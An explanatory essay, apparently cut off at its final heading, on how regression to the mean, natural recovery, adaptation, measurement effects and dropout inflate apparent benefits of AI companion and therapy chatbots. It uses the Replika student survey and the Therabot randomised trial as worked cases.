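# Separating an AI companion's effect from users' natural recovery in wellbeing studies

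## Why people who start using a chatbot often feel better anyway

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Therapy chatbots are a related product, based on the methods of psychotherapy and offered to people with depression, anxiety or ordinary distress. Researchers usually want to know whether these chatbots improve wellbeing, and the simplest way to find out is to give users the same questionnaire when they start and again some weeks later. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash, uses this design over users' first four weeks, with the hypothesis that their psychological functioning would improve.

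People rarely start confiding in a chatbot at a random time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among heavier users. It suggests one possible explanation is that people with lower wellbeing are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them heavily. If so, many users fill in their first questionnaire at a low point and would tend to feel better later even without the chatbot.

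A person who downloads a companion app in a bad week and feels better a month later might have improved without it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes a similar case. One man had been through a painful break with a close friend and remembered being under enormous stress. Through talking to his companion, he recalled, "I gradually started to feel better." The companion may well have helped him, but people also gradually feel better after losing a friend when they have no companion to talk to, and he can't know how he would have felt without his. Users in this position can easily credit the app for an improvement that had another cause.

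An app's causal effect on a person is the difference between how they feel after using it and how they would have felt at the same moment without it. Suppose a user scores 14 on a depression questionnaire in a bad week and 9 a month later, where lower is better. If the score would have fallen to 10 without the app, the app accounts for only one point of the five-point improvement. If it would have fallen to 7, the app did harm, even though the user improved. Nobody can observe the score the user would have had without the app, so researchers have to estimate it, and in practice they can only estimate group averages.

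A within-group change, meaning the difference between one group's average before and after, contains the effect of the app along with much else. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, distinguish five sources of change during psychological treatment. For chatbot users a slightly longer list is more useful:

- regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average when measured again;
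- natural recovery, improvement that would have happened without the intervention because distress passes or circumstances change;
- adaptation, people's gradual return towards their usual level of wellbeing after a change in their lives;
- the placebo effect, which comes from expectation and the experience of being treated;
- the effect of being measured, since answering a questionnaire can alter later answers to it;
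- selective dropout, where the people who leave a study differ from those who stay;
- any effect specific to the AI.

These sources of improvement overlap. When a user's mood lifts over three weeks, the user experiences natural recovery, and the same change also appears in the study's data as regression to the mean. Researchers therefore cannot always measure each rival explanation separately and subtract it from the total improvement.

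### Regression to the mean, worked through

Francis Galton described the phenomenon more than a century ago, after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives a numerical example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations (the typical spread around the average) of 2 and 2.8 inches, and their heights have a correlation of 0.5. The straight line that best predicts a child's height from a parent's has a slope equal to the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7. A parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above average, should have a child of about 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above average.

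Now replace parent and child with the same person's first and second score on a questionnaire. If nothing happens to the population in between, the mean m and the standard deviation are the same both times. The ratio of standard deviations is then 1, the slope is simply the test-retest correlation r, and a person who first scored x has an expected second score of

m + r(x − m).

The expected drop is (1 − r)(x − m), where x is the first score, m is the mean, and r is the correlation between first and second scores. For a first score above the mean, the drop grows with the distance from the mean and is zero only if r is exactly 1.

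Each score can be split into a lasting part and a passing part. The passing part comes from things like a sleepless night, an argument that morning or a misread question. People with very high scores tend to be high on both parts. At the second measurement the lasting part remains, but the passing part is new and averages zero, so the group's average score falls.

An invented example shows how large regression to the mean can be. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is a common cut-off. Suppose that scores in a population are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, and that scores a month apart correlate at 0.7. A study admits everyone who scores 10 or more, about a fifth of the population. Their average score is about 12.8, which is 6.8 points above the population mean. A month later their expected average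 is 6 + 0.7 × 6.8, or about 10.8. They have dropped by 2 points without treatment, and about 43% of them now score below the cut-off. The population average has not changed because other people's scores have risen over the same month, but the study excluded those people because they started below 10.

Researchers usually report such changes as an effect size, the difference divided by a standard deviation, with 0.2 conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Dividing by the population's standard deviation of 5 gives 0.41. But a researcher who has met only the screened group will probably divide by that group's own standard deviation. Because the cut-off has removed everyone below 10, this is only about 2.4, and the identical drop becomes an effect size of about 0.87. The answer also depends heavily on r:

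| Test-retest correlation | Average at retest | Drop in points | Effect size, population's SD | Effect size, screened group's SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 0.70 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The value in the top row is plausible. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Emotion‐Focused Therapy for Self‐Criticism* cites a median before-and-after correlation of 0.59 across 811 studies, while several earlier meta-analyses assumed 0.7 to 0.75. Trials often screen participants, which narrows the range of scores and makes the correlations somewhat low for this purpose, so 0.7 seems a fair middle value.

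Real PHQ-9 scores are skewed, with most people near the bottom and a long tail of high scores. In the US survey data behind *Distributional patterns of item responses and total scores on the PHQ-9*, 31.9% of people scored zero, and the frequency of each higher score fell roughly exponentially. *Stability of the Distribution of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Scores Against Age* gives averages between 2.7 and 3.7 for different age groups, with standard deviations from 3.7 to 5.1. Even with this skew, a before-and-after study can show improvement that the chatbot did not cause. On the fitted exponential curve, people scoring 10 or above would average about 14, which is further from their population's mean than in the invented example. If the straight-line formula still held with r at 0.7, their average would drop by a little over 3 points.

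The expected drop depends on which mean is used. Companion users are not a random sample of the US population, and a group of habitually unhappy people regresses towards its own average score, which is higher than the population's. *Scientific Misunderstanding* makes the related objection that "regression" describes a pattern without explaining it, since the mean a person moves towards depends on the group in which the analyst places them. The objection is sound up to a point. Something concrete has to lower each score, such as a question misread the first time or an argument that has since been resolved. The formula gives only the expected size of the drop from all such causes together, for a given correlation and reference group.

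### How often depression lifts without treatment

In *Estimating remission from untreated major depression*, Whiteford, Harris and colleagues (2012) pooled 19 studies that followed people with untreated major depression. They counted people as remitted if they no longer met the criteria for diagnosis or scored below the threshold on a standard scale. For adults in primary care, they used a model to estimate remission rates of 23% within 3 months, 32% within 6 months and 53% within a year. People on trial waiting lists remitted less often. The samples probably contained too many mild and moderate cases, and Whiteford and colleagues warn against applying the figures to severe depression.

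Mekonen, Ford and colleagues (2022) found a lower short-term rate in a more recent paper, *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?* They used only waiting-list groups, and across 16 groups followed for 4 to 12 weeks, 12.5% of people remitted (confidence interval 7.8% to 18%). The shorter follow-up explains some of the gap between 12.5% and 23%, but the source of the samples probably explains more, since Whiteford and colleagues had already found lower remission on waiting lists. For a chatbot trial that lasts a month or two and recruits people with diagnosed depression, a rate nearer one in eight is the better guess. Neither figure describes people who download a companion after a bad week, who often have no disorder.

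Among young people, who are heavy users of companions, recovery within a year looks about as common as it does in adults. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* (Roach, Sureshkumar and colleagues, 2023) found that 54% of untreated people aged 10 to 24 had recovered after a year, based on five studies with 1,011 participants. The studies recruited through schools and other places of education, and had no record of how long participants had already had symptoms. Roach and colleagues suggest that future researchers who cannot recruit a control group might compare their results with the 54%. This is risky when evaluating a chatbot because, by the paper's own calculation, the recovery rate in a new untreated sample could plausibly fall anywhere between 34% and 74%. If 65% of a chatbot's users recovered, researchers could not tell from that figure whether the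 chatbot had helped.

Full remission is a demanding standard, and average scores improve more easily. Tong and colleagues combined the control groups from 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and measured how much people improved without the treatment being tested. Within eight weeks, they improved by an average effect size of 0.36. Some were receiving ordinary care from a doctor or therapist, so the waiting-list groups, which improved by 0.23, give a closer estimate of how depression changes without treatment. Improvement also rose with initial severity, from 0.12 in samples with mild symptoms to 0.32 in moderate ones and 0.57 in severe ones. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, although severely depressed people also have more room to improve and more reason to seek help elsewhere.

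People who go untreated in a study are rarely inactive. In *Two in one*, a trial of an internet programme for chronic pain and depressive symptoms, people on the waiting list improved notably too. Among the possible reasons, the paper lists other treatments or ways of coping that they found while they waited. Chatbot users also do things that could improve their wellbeing, such as calling friends, changing jobs and starting medication.

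*Depression Symptom Trajectories and Associated Risk Factors among Adolescents in Chile* reports that pupils in a school trial improved whether or not they received the programme being tested. Their depression scores fell by an average of 2.3 points a year, about 0.22 of a standard deviation, and the programme had no meaningful effect. An earlier study of a school prevention programme had reported a mean change of similar size among the adolescents who received it. Without a comparison group, the Chilean programme would have looked as effective as the earlier one.

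### Adaptation, and the people who do not adapt

People often turn to an AI companion after a break-up, a move to a new city or a lost job. Psychologists long held that people quickly and almost completely return to a personal set point of happiness after such events. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* traces this idea, the "hedonic treadmill", through work that attributed nearly all stable differences in wellbeing to personality and genes. If this always held, almost any user who arrived after a setback would soon return to normal, with or without the app.

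Later studies that followed the same people for years weakened the claim. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* summarises findings on life satisfaction by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues. People adapted completely to marriage, but had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even many years later. In a meta-analysis cited in *Predicting wellbeing over one year*, some people adapted to their new circumstances while others did not.

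The improvement to expect in a chatbot study therefore depends on who signs up. People who have recently been through a break-up should recover a good deal in a month without the app, while long-term unemployed or disabled users should recover less. Two companion apps with identical effects could thus show quite different before-and-after changes. Adaptation can also reduce an app's benefit over a longer period, because any lift from the novelty of a new companion may fade as the user gets used to it.

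### Questionnaires and missing users

People tend to report more distress the first time someone asks. *Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) tested this by recruiting 2,305 people online on one day and randomly assigning them to answer a mood survey either on each of the next two days or on the second day only. By the second day, both groups had had the same amount of time to feel better or worse, so their answers should have matched. But people answering for the first time rated their anxiety at 2.36 on a five-point scale, against 2.02 for those who had answered the day before, an effect size of 0.33. The difference was 0.26 for negative mood in general and close to zero for vigour. A diary study of more than 1,200 women in Germany, which the paper cites, found no such elevation, but the paper's own experiments were larger, with 5,285 participants in all. An effect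 of a third of a standard deviation is as large as many interventions achieve.

Clinical records show a similar early drop in symptoms. Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, examined 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that provides therapy over the internet. Patients filled in a symptom questionnaire when they referred themselves online and another when they first logged in for treatment, after a median wait of 51 days. Before any therapy, depression had improved by an effect size of 0.38 and insomnia by 0.58, while social anxiety had barely changed. Waiting times varied with the clinic's staffing and demand, so Huhn and colleagues could check whether patients who waited longer improved more. They did, but only slightly. Huhn and colleagues estimated that the passage of time accounted for about 19% of the drop in depression and 8% of the drop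 in insomnia. The rest of each drop was much the same however long patients had waited.

That remainder could come from error in the first questionnaire, from patients who emphasized their symptoms to get help, or from relief at having finally been assessed. The records cannot separate these. It could also include some quick natural recovery, since recovery within days would look immediate compared with a typical wait of seven weeks. Whatever the cause, chatbot researchers who take their "before" score from the sign-up form will probably count an improvement that happened before the user had exchanged more than a few messages with the chatbot.

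Average wellbeing can also appear to improve because unhappier users don't return for the second questionnaire. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and about a year later obtained answers from 439 of them, or 37%. Suppose ten users start a study, five with a depression score of 14 and five with a score of 8, for an average of 11. If three of the unhappier ones leave and nobody's mood changes, the average falls to 9.7. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the people who answered twice, but they still miss anyone who got worse and left for that reason. Dropout can also make the results look worse, because users who recover may delete the app and ignore the survey, while those who still need it remain.

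### What random assignment equalises

All of these problems come from comparing people with their own earlier selves. The remedy is to compare them with other people who were in the same state at the same time, and the most reliable way to find such people is to assign the chatbot at random. Suppose the invented group that averages 12.8 on the PHQ-9 is split by coin toss, with half getting a chatbot and half getting nothing. Both halves contain the same mixture of bad weeks, recent break-ups and misread questions, and without the chatbot both would be expected to average 10.8 a month later. If the chatbot half ends at 8.8, its within-group change is 4 points, but the between-group effect, the difference between the two halves, is 2. This comparison removes regression to the mean, natural recovery and adaptation without anyone having to estimate them.

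Random assignment makes groups equal only on average. In the invented example, with 50 people in each group, the two averages could easily end up a point and a half apart by luck alone. With 500 in each group, that gap shrinks to about half a point. An apparent benefit of 2 points in a small trial may therefore be mostly noise.

In practice, before-and-after effect sizes are much larger than between-group ones. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 333 trials of therapy with human support. People who received therapy improved by an effect size of 1.48 from before to after, but at the end of treatment they differed from the control groups by only 0.77. In the trials that used a waiting list, the therapy groups improved by 1.52 and the waiting-list groups by 0.37. Subtracting one from the other gives 1.15,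 but the measured difference at the end was 0.95. Part of this mismatch probably comes from the problem in the PHQ-9 example, because the before-and-after figures divide by the spread of scores at the start, which entry cut-offs have narrowed, while the between-group figure is based on scores at the end. If a developer compares a chatbot's before-and-after effect size with the between-group effect size of psychotherapy, the comparison therefore favours the chatbot.

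Random assignment accounts for differences between people that existed before the trial, but not for what happens afterwards. The effect of being measured cancels out only if both groups answer the same questionnaires on the same days, and dropout can still bias the comparison if people leave the two groups for different reasons. Expectations of improvement are harder to equalise because participants in a trial of a talking treatment generally know immediately which group they are in. How much these expectations contribute to the difference between the groups depends on what the control group receives.

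A no-contact control group gets no intervention and no promise of one, and hears from the researchers only when a questionnaire is due. A waiting-list control group also gets nothing during the study, but the researchers promise its members the intervention afterwards. They may put off helping themselves while they wait, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. An active control group does something else that takes similar effort, such as reading a self-help book or keeping a diary. A sham control group uses an app that looks like the tested one but lacks the component that the developers think works, so that both groups can expect roughly the same benefit.

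Some trials need more than one control group. *The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome*, the protocol for a trial on placebo responses in depression, adds a group that receives no treatment, because a placebo group's improvement combines the placebo effect with remission that would have happened anyway. The same applies to chatbot trials, where the difference between groups estimates how much more the chatbot helped than whatever the control group received. A chatbot that does no better than a self-help book may still do much better than nothing, but a trial that compares it only with the book cannot show whether it does.

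## Replika users who credit the app with their recovery

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no control group, so their claim rests on their own judgement of what would have happened without the app.

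Maples and colleagues collected the answers in late 2021. They emailed randomly selected people from a list of Replika users and accepted students who were at least 18 and had used the app for more than a month. About three quarters of the participants lived in the United States. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and each participant received a $20 gift card. The sample was still self-selected, because the people emailed decided whether to respond, and the main text of the paper gives no response rate.

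The students filled in one scale of loneliness and another of how much support they felt they had from other people. They also answered 13 open questions about their lives, what they believed Replika was, and what they thought had come of using it. The researchers then sorted the written answers into four kinds of benefit, which could overlap:

| Benefit that students described | Share of the 1,006 |
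|---|---|
| Replika as a friend or companion who is always there and does not judge | 50% |
| Something like therapy | 18% |
| Changes in how they acted or thought, such as handling stress better | 24% |
| Replika stopped them from attempting suicide | 3% |
| None of these | 37% |

Few students complained. One felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five objected that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable. About 8% said that the app displaced their contact with other people, while nearly three times as many said it stimulated such contact.

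On the loneliness scale, 90% of the students counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Maples and colleagues compared this with an earlier figure of 53% for US students. But the students filled in the scale only once, after at least a month with the app. Their high scores are consistent with lonely students seeking out Replika, with Replika making students lonelier, or with Replika helping students who had been even lonelier before. Maples and colleagues suggest that many of the students were either in a time of transition or chronically lonely. Those in transition would be more likely than the chronically lonely to recover within months, with or without the app.

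### What thirty people's testimony can establish

There is little reason to doubt that the thirty meant what they wrote, since the survey had not asked whether Replika had prevented a suicide. One student wrote that Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

Some of the thirty may also be right to credit the app. Suppose a person was about to act, opened the app, talked for an hour and then decided against it. That person knows the order of events, and fewer other things can change in an hour than in a month. This is better evidence than a general sense that life has improved since getting the app. It is still incomplete, because the urge might have passed anyway, or the person might have phoned a friend instead if the app hadn't been there.

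Even if the app did cause a user's recovery, the companion may not have been the part responsible. At the time, when users typed keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse, Replika immediately referred them to a crisis line. A student saved by that referral could truthfully credit Replika, but a search engine or a simple scripted app could have given the same phone number.

Maples and colleagues calculated the 3% by dividing thirty by all the students surveyed. It is not a success rate, because the paper does not report how many students had been suicidal while using Replika. Suppose that 150 had been, that all their crises passed for reasons unrelated to the app, and that one in five credited it anyway. The survey would then contain thirty such reports even though Replika had ended none of the crises. The number of students it helped in this way could also be higher than thirty,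 since others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

The survey was also bound to miss the app's worst failures, because it could not include students who had died by suicide while using Replika, and it excluded those who gave up on the app within a month, perhaps because it had made them feel worse. Maples and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots might do harm, and cite a Belgian newspaper report about a man who talked to a chatbot called Eliza. According to the headline, his wife believed he would still be alive without those conversations. Her testimony is the same kind of evidence as that of the thirty students and has the same weakness.

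Maples and colleagues compared the thirty with the other 976 students, whom they call the comparison group. The thirty were more likely to report feelings of depression (23% against 6%) and to describe using Replika as a kind of therapist, but were no more likely to be lonely. Because both groups used Replika, the comparison can show how students who credit the app differ from the rest, but not whether they are right to credit it.

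Maples and colleagues waver on this point. They caution that, because of selection bias and possible evidence to the contrary, the positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about efficacy. But elsewhere they ask, "How did Replika become a life-saving mechanism for these students?", which assumes that it did. They also describe the finding in two ways. In the body of the paper, thirty students say that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide, whereas in the abstract 3% say that it "halted their suicidal ideation", meaning their thoughts of suicide. These are different claims, because many people who have such thoughts never make an attempt. The paper's *Author Correction*, published a month later, changed neither description and only added the source of funding, a seed grant from a Stanford University institute.

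Later papers have repeated the abstract's version of the finding. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, reports that 3% of Replika users said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts, and suggests that chatbots may work mainly by easing loneliness and helping people regulate their emotions. The Replika survey measured loneliness only once, so it cannot show that anything eased it. The same review cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately to a crisis. That result does not refute the thirty students' accounts, since a companion might keep someone talking through a bad night and still fall well short of a clinical standard.

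### Crediting someone else for one's own work

People may misjudge what caused their own recovery partly because they tend not to notice themselves coming to terms with disappointing outcomes. Research has found that they are good at this, particularly when the outcome cannot be changed. The pain researcher Tasha Stanton describes one such experiment in the first part of *The illusion of external agency*, a blog post for the International Association for the Study of Pain. Participants expected to like a photograph equally well whether or not they could later swap it for another, but those who could not swap it liked theirs more.

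*The illusion of external agency* (Gilbert, Brown and colleagues, 2000), from which Stanton's post takes its title, tested whether people who do not realise that they have talked themselves into being pleased with an outcome conclude that somebody arranged it for them. Such a benefactor would need to know what the person would like, wish them well, and have the power to bring the outcome about. According to Stanton's second post, participants in each of three experiments dealt with an agent that they knew to have two of these qualities, and they judged how far it had the third. The researchers varied how easily participants could come to like a mediocre outcome.

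The first experiment dealt with power. *Science Journal* (2007), a column on the website Edge, describes how women volunteers were told they would need a likeable and trustworthy partner for a task. Each picked one of four folders without seeing inside. All four held the same biography, of someone neither likeable nor trustworthy. The women read it generously, and took a remark that the partner did not like people as a sign that she was discerning. When they then read other biographies, they judged their own partner clearly the best. The experimenter then told them, falsely, that a subliminal message had guided their choice, and they believed it.

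In the second experiment, the agent was an electronic device, and participants judged how much insight it had into their taste in music. In the third, the agent was another participant who gave them a stuffed animal, and they judged how kindly the gift was meant. In all three experiments, the people who had been able to generate their own satisfaction were especially likely to credit the agent with a quality it lacked.

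Users may credit a companion app with their recovery because it remembers what they tell it, replies warmly, and is available whenever they want to talk. It can easily seem to have the insight, goodwill and power to help. For example, a student might spend six weeks of evenings telling Replika about a break-up and end up thinking that the relationship was wrong from the start. Much of that rethinking is the student's own, and might have happened while writing in a diary or taking a shower. But the student may credit Replika with the change, because they remember the conversations and may not have noticed their own rethinking.

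This extends the experiments a long way. Gilbert and colleagues studied satisfaction with partners, music and a toy, which are much smaller matters than recovery from a suicidal crisis. They also knew that the subliminal message did not exist, whereas Replika does reply to its users and could have helped. In *The Vagaries of Religious Experience* (2005), Gilbert recalls asking a deeply religious collaborator how he felt about showing that people mistake the products of their own minds for the work of powerful outside agents. The collaborator said he felt fine, since "God doesn't want us to confuse our miracles with his." His logic was sound, because showing that people sometimes credit an agent that did nothing doesn't prove that every agent they credit did nothing.

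People also attribute bad outcomes to outside agents. In the gambling experiments of *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, participants were most likely to suspect another person's influence when they lost, although they knew that wins and losses were equally probable. If the same holds for chatbots, users who feel worse would be more likely to blame the app than users who feel better would be to credit it. The shortage of complaints in the Replika survey would then count slightly in the app's favour, except that dissatisfied users had probably left before the survey reached them.

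The thirty students were also more likely than the others to see Replika as human-like and as an intelligence. Perhaps they came to see it that way because it had helped them so much. It is equally possible that people who already see an app as human-like are more likely to credit it with a recovery it did not cause.

### Opening the app at the worst moment

Clinical psychologists have listed 26 reasons why a useless or even harmful therapy can seem to work. The reasons fall into three groups. In the first, the client only appears to have changed. In the second, the client has improved because of something outside the therapy. In the third, the improvement comes from features that any treatment would share, such as attention or hope. All three can mislead therapists and researchers as well as clients, and some of the reasons apply especially to a chatbot that is available at any hour.

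Replika users can open the app when they feel worst, whereas a therapist with fixed appointments sees clients on good days and bad ones. For example, a user whose distress averages 4 on a scale of 10 might open Replika whenever it reaches 8. If distress levels an hour apart correlate at 0.6, regression to the mean alone would lower the expected level to 6.4 after an hour. The user would repeatedly feel better after a chat, and the app would look more effective each time. A user who opens it on every bad night also can't compare those nights with bad nights when they didn't use it.

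Users can overlook other help for a similar reason. If a student starts seeing a counsellor, takes up running and talks to Replika every night, any of the three could explain why they feel better, but they may credit the app because it was the only one they were using each time they felt relief. In the survey, the thirty were more likely than other students to say they would turn to academic counsellors for guidance. Some of them may therefore have had human help as well, though the paper does not say whether they did.

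Even if Replika did help a student, the benefit may have come from something it shares with other treatments. If putting their worries into words helped, a diary or a patient listener might have helped as much. The student's account could be accurate without showing whether an AI was needed.

Faulty memory can also lead users to overstate their recovery. The psychology textbook chapter *Treatment Effectiveness*, published by Macmillan, explains that people who badly want a treatment to work may misremember their original symptoms as worse than they were, and so see an improvement that did not happen. Researchers first noticed this while evaluating a study-skills class. Suppose a Replika user would have scored 12 on a depression questionnaire in October, scores 9 in December, and remembers October as a 15. The user will sincerely report a 6-point improvement when the real one was 3 points.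 Maples and colleagues had no scores from before the students began using Replika, so they could not check the students' memories of how bad things had been.

### Rare rescues and trial averages

None of this shows that the thirty were wrong, and an ordinary trial might not show it either. Suppose Replika rescues 3% of its users, leaving each of them 10 points better on the PHQ-9 than they would otherwise have been, and does nothing for anyone else. The average benefit would then be 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is an effect size of 0.06, and a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. A trial with a few hundred participants would most likely find no significant effect, even if the app had saved the lives of some of that 3%.

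Antidepressants may show a similar pattern. Macmillan's chapter describes an analysis in which the drugs did no better than a placebo for people with mild or moderate depression but much better for people with severe depression. A trial limited to mildly depressed people would have missed the benefit. Trials of companions that exclude anyone at risk of suicide, for understandable reasons, would leave out people like the thirty students.

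Small trials can miss rare harms as easily as rare benefits. If a companion greatly helped 3% of its users and harmed another 3% to the same degree, the average would not change. Neither group would stand out unless the researchers had planned to count suicide attempts and other serious events separately.

To test the students' claim, researchers could first ask all users about suicidal thoughts and past attempts when they sign up, before the app can have affected their mood or memory. They would need to keep following people who stop using the app, and use hospital and death records for those who no longer reply. This would give the total number of at-risk users, against which to compare the number who credit the app, and would reveal users who got worse. With users' consent, researchers could also check the time-stamped conversations from the nights in question to see whether the user had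 mentioned suicide, whether the app had replied with a crisis number, and how long the conversation went on afterwards. These records could reveal a false memory, but estimating the app's effect would still require a randomised trial.

In such a trial, researchers could give everyone the same crisis contacts and human follow-up, so that nobody would lose access to emergency help, and offer the companion to a randomly chosen half. If 1% of the control group attempted suicide during the trial and the companion halved that rate, the researchers would need roughly 4,700 people in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is far more people than in a typical psychology experiment, but a tiny fraction of Replika's users.

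## Therabot against a waiting list

A much-publicised randomised trial with 210 people tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire built. Therabot is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It uses a language model to write its own replies, whereas older therapy chatbots mostly followed scripts. Valley News (2026) calls it the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial.

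In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues enrolled 210 adults from across the United States, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had symptoms of depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many people were in more than one group. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

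For the first four weeks, Therabot prompted its users every day to talk to it. For the next four, the prompts stopped but users could keep using the app. People on the waiting list got access after week eight. Both groups answered the same questionnaires at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks. Only seven people dropped out, too few to explain much of the result.

| Symptom scale | Week | Change with Therabot | Change on waiting list | Difference | Published effect size |
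|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 4 | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 8 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 | 0.90 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 4 | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 | 0.84 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 8 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 2.07 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns (0 to 100) | 4 | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 | 0.82 |
| Weight concerns (0 to 100) | 8 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 6.53 | 0.63 |

These effects are medium to large by the usual convention and unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates are imprecise. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.18 for weight concerns at eight weeks, which ranges from almost no benefit to a very large one. For depression at four weeks, the interval around the 3.5-point difference is roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points, assuming the 142 people were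 split about evenly.

The effect sizes also depend on what the differences in depression scores are divided by. Dividing by the standard deviation of individual changes, about 6 points, gives 0.58 and 0.62. The published values of 0.85 and 0.90 imply a divisor of about 4 points. It is therefore safer to use the difference in points than the effect size when comparing this trial with others that used the PHQ-9.

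About 95% of the Therabot group used the app. On average they sent 260 messages (range 1 to 1,557) and spent a little over six hours on it. Users rated their bond with the chatbot on a standard questionnaire about working with a therapist, and their average of 3.59 was close to the norm for outpatients in psychotherapy. The rating can't show that the bond caused their improvement, because people who are recovering may think more warmly of whatever they are using.

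Users also rated the app 5.4 out of 7 for feeling better after a session. But use rose at times such as the middle of the night, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. If people opened Therabot when they felt worst, many would have felt somewhat better an hour later anyway.

### Where the 51% comes from

Dartmouth's announcement reported average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes within the Therabot group, and the announcement gave no corresponding figures for the waiting list. The percentages match the eight-week changes in the table. If a fall of 7.93 points on the PHQ-9 is 51%, users started at an average of about 15.5, and the four-week fall of 6.13 points was only about 39%.

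Random assignment makes it likely that the waiting-list group started from much the same averages. On that assumption, the same calculation can be made for both groups:

| Symptom | Publicised reduction | Reduction on the waiting list | Reduction left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| Anxiety | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| Weight concerns | 19% | 7% | 12% |

Depression among people on the waiting list, who had no access to Therabot, improved by more than half as much as the publicised figure for Therabot users. Their anxiety and weight concerns improved by a little over a third as much.

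Therabot's advantage over the waiting list had already appeared by week four. Over the next four weeks, depression scores fell by another 1.80 points among Therabot users and by 1.59 points in the waiting-list group. In that second month, the waiting-list group improved slightly more than the users on anxiety and weight concerns. The publicised figures include this month, when the gap between the groups barely changed.

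Regression to the mean could account for the waiting list's early improvement. In the invented population used earlier, with a mean of 6 and a correlation of 0.7 between scores a month apart, people who start at 15.5 should drop by about 2.9 points in a month. The real waiting-list group's average score dropped by 2.63 points. This similarity doesn't prove that regression was the whole cause.

Individual users would have found it hard to tell what Therabot had done for them. A fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is usually considered enough to matter to a patient. If individual changes followed a normal distribution, about 69% of Therabot users and 45% of the waiting list had improved by at least that much at eight weeks. So unless Therabot kept some people from improving that much, roughly two thirds of the users who did would have done so on the waiting list too, though they could sincerely have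 credited the app.

### What the waiting list leaves in

Regression to the mean, natural recovery, adaptation and the effect of being measured distort before-and-after studies. Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list should remove most of that distortion.

About 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, and The Mental Elf criticizes the trial paper for giving little detail about this. Random assignment should have divided these people fairly evenly, so other treatment would bias the comparison only if the two groups then started or stopped it at different rates. People on the waiting list could have sought help elsewhere, which would make Therabot seem less effective, or delayed seeking it because they expected the app in eight weeks, which would make Therabot seem more effective.

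The remaining difference of 3.5 points combines the effects of everything that only Therabot's users received. They had a new app, a daily reminder to think about how they felt, a chance to put it into words, and whatever the AI's replies added. They also knew they were getting the treatment, and they rated their own symptoms, so hoping to improve could have lowered their scores even if the therapeutic content of the replies did nothing.

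Therabot's advantage in depression did not shrink at follow-up, after the daily prompts had stopped, which suggests that users didn't need the prompts to keep it. But the prompts may have helped create the advantage in the first month, and only a control group that received the same prompts could show whether they did.

The trial also included some human help. Staff reviewed Therabot's replies after they were sent, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. According to The Mental Elf, Heinz and colleagues planned equal contact with the waiting list where possible, but people on the waiting list had no Therabot replies to correct. There were so few contacts that they probably had little effect on the averages. Still, the result applies to a supervised chatbot, and a commercial app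 may not have staff reviewing its replies.

### Whether waiting is worse than nothing

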